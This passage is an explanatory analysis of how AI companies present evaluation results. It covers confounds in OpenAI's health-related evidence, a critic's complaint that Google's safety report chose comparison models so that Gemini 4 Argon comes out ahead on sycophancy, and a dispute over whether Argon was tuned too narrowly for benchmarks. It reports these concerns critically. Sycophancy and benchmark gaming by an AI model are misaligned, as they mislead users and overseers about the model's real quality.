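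The three results support each other, and the last comes from questions that people asked in real use, but they are not fully independent. OpenAI's physicians help write its rubrics, and the panel judged similar qualities, such as accuracy and completeness. The 71% figure has no control group. People may have asked different questions in the later month, and OpenAI may have made other changes to ChatGPT. None of the three results includes follow-up on whether patients got the right treatment.

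OpenAI also chose which results to publish. Companies have an obvious reason to announce that their measures agree and much less reason to reveal a disagreement that users haven't noticed, so the published cases can't show how often scores and user value diverge. Even a long report can present results selectively. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Google's 217-page safety report on the model switches between two older models for comparison so that Argon always comes out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy.

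The launch of Argon also led to a dispute about its benchmark results. Citing Bloomberg, Focus' *Gemini 4 Argon разочарует на практике* reported that some Google employees found the model worse at practical programming than those results implied. Google denied this, and Schoon (2026) reported in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* that the company stood by the model. Critics suspected that Google had trained Argon too narrowly for benchmarks. Employees' impressions can't establish that, and the public couldn't test it because they did not yet have access to the model.
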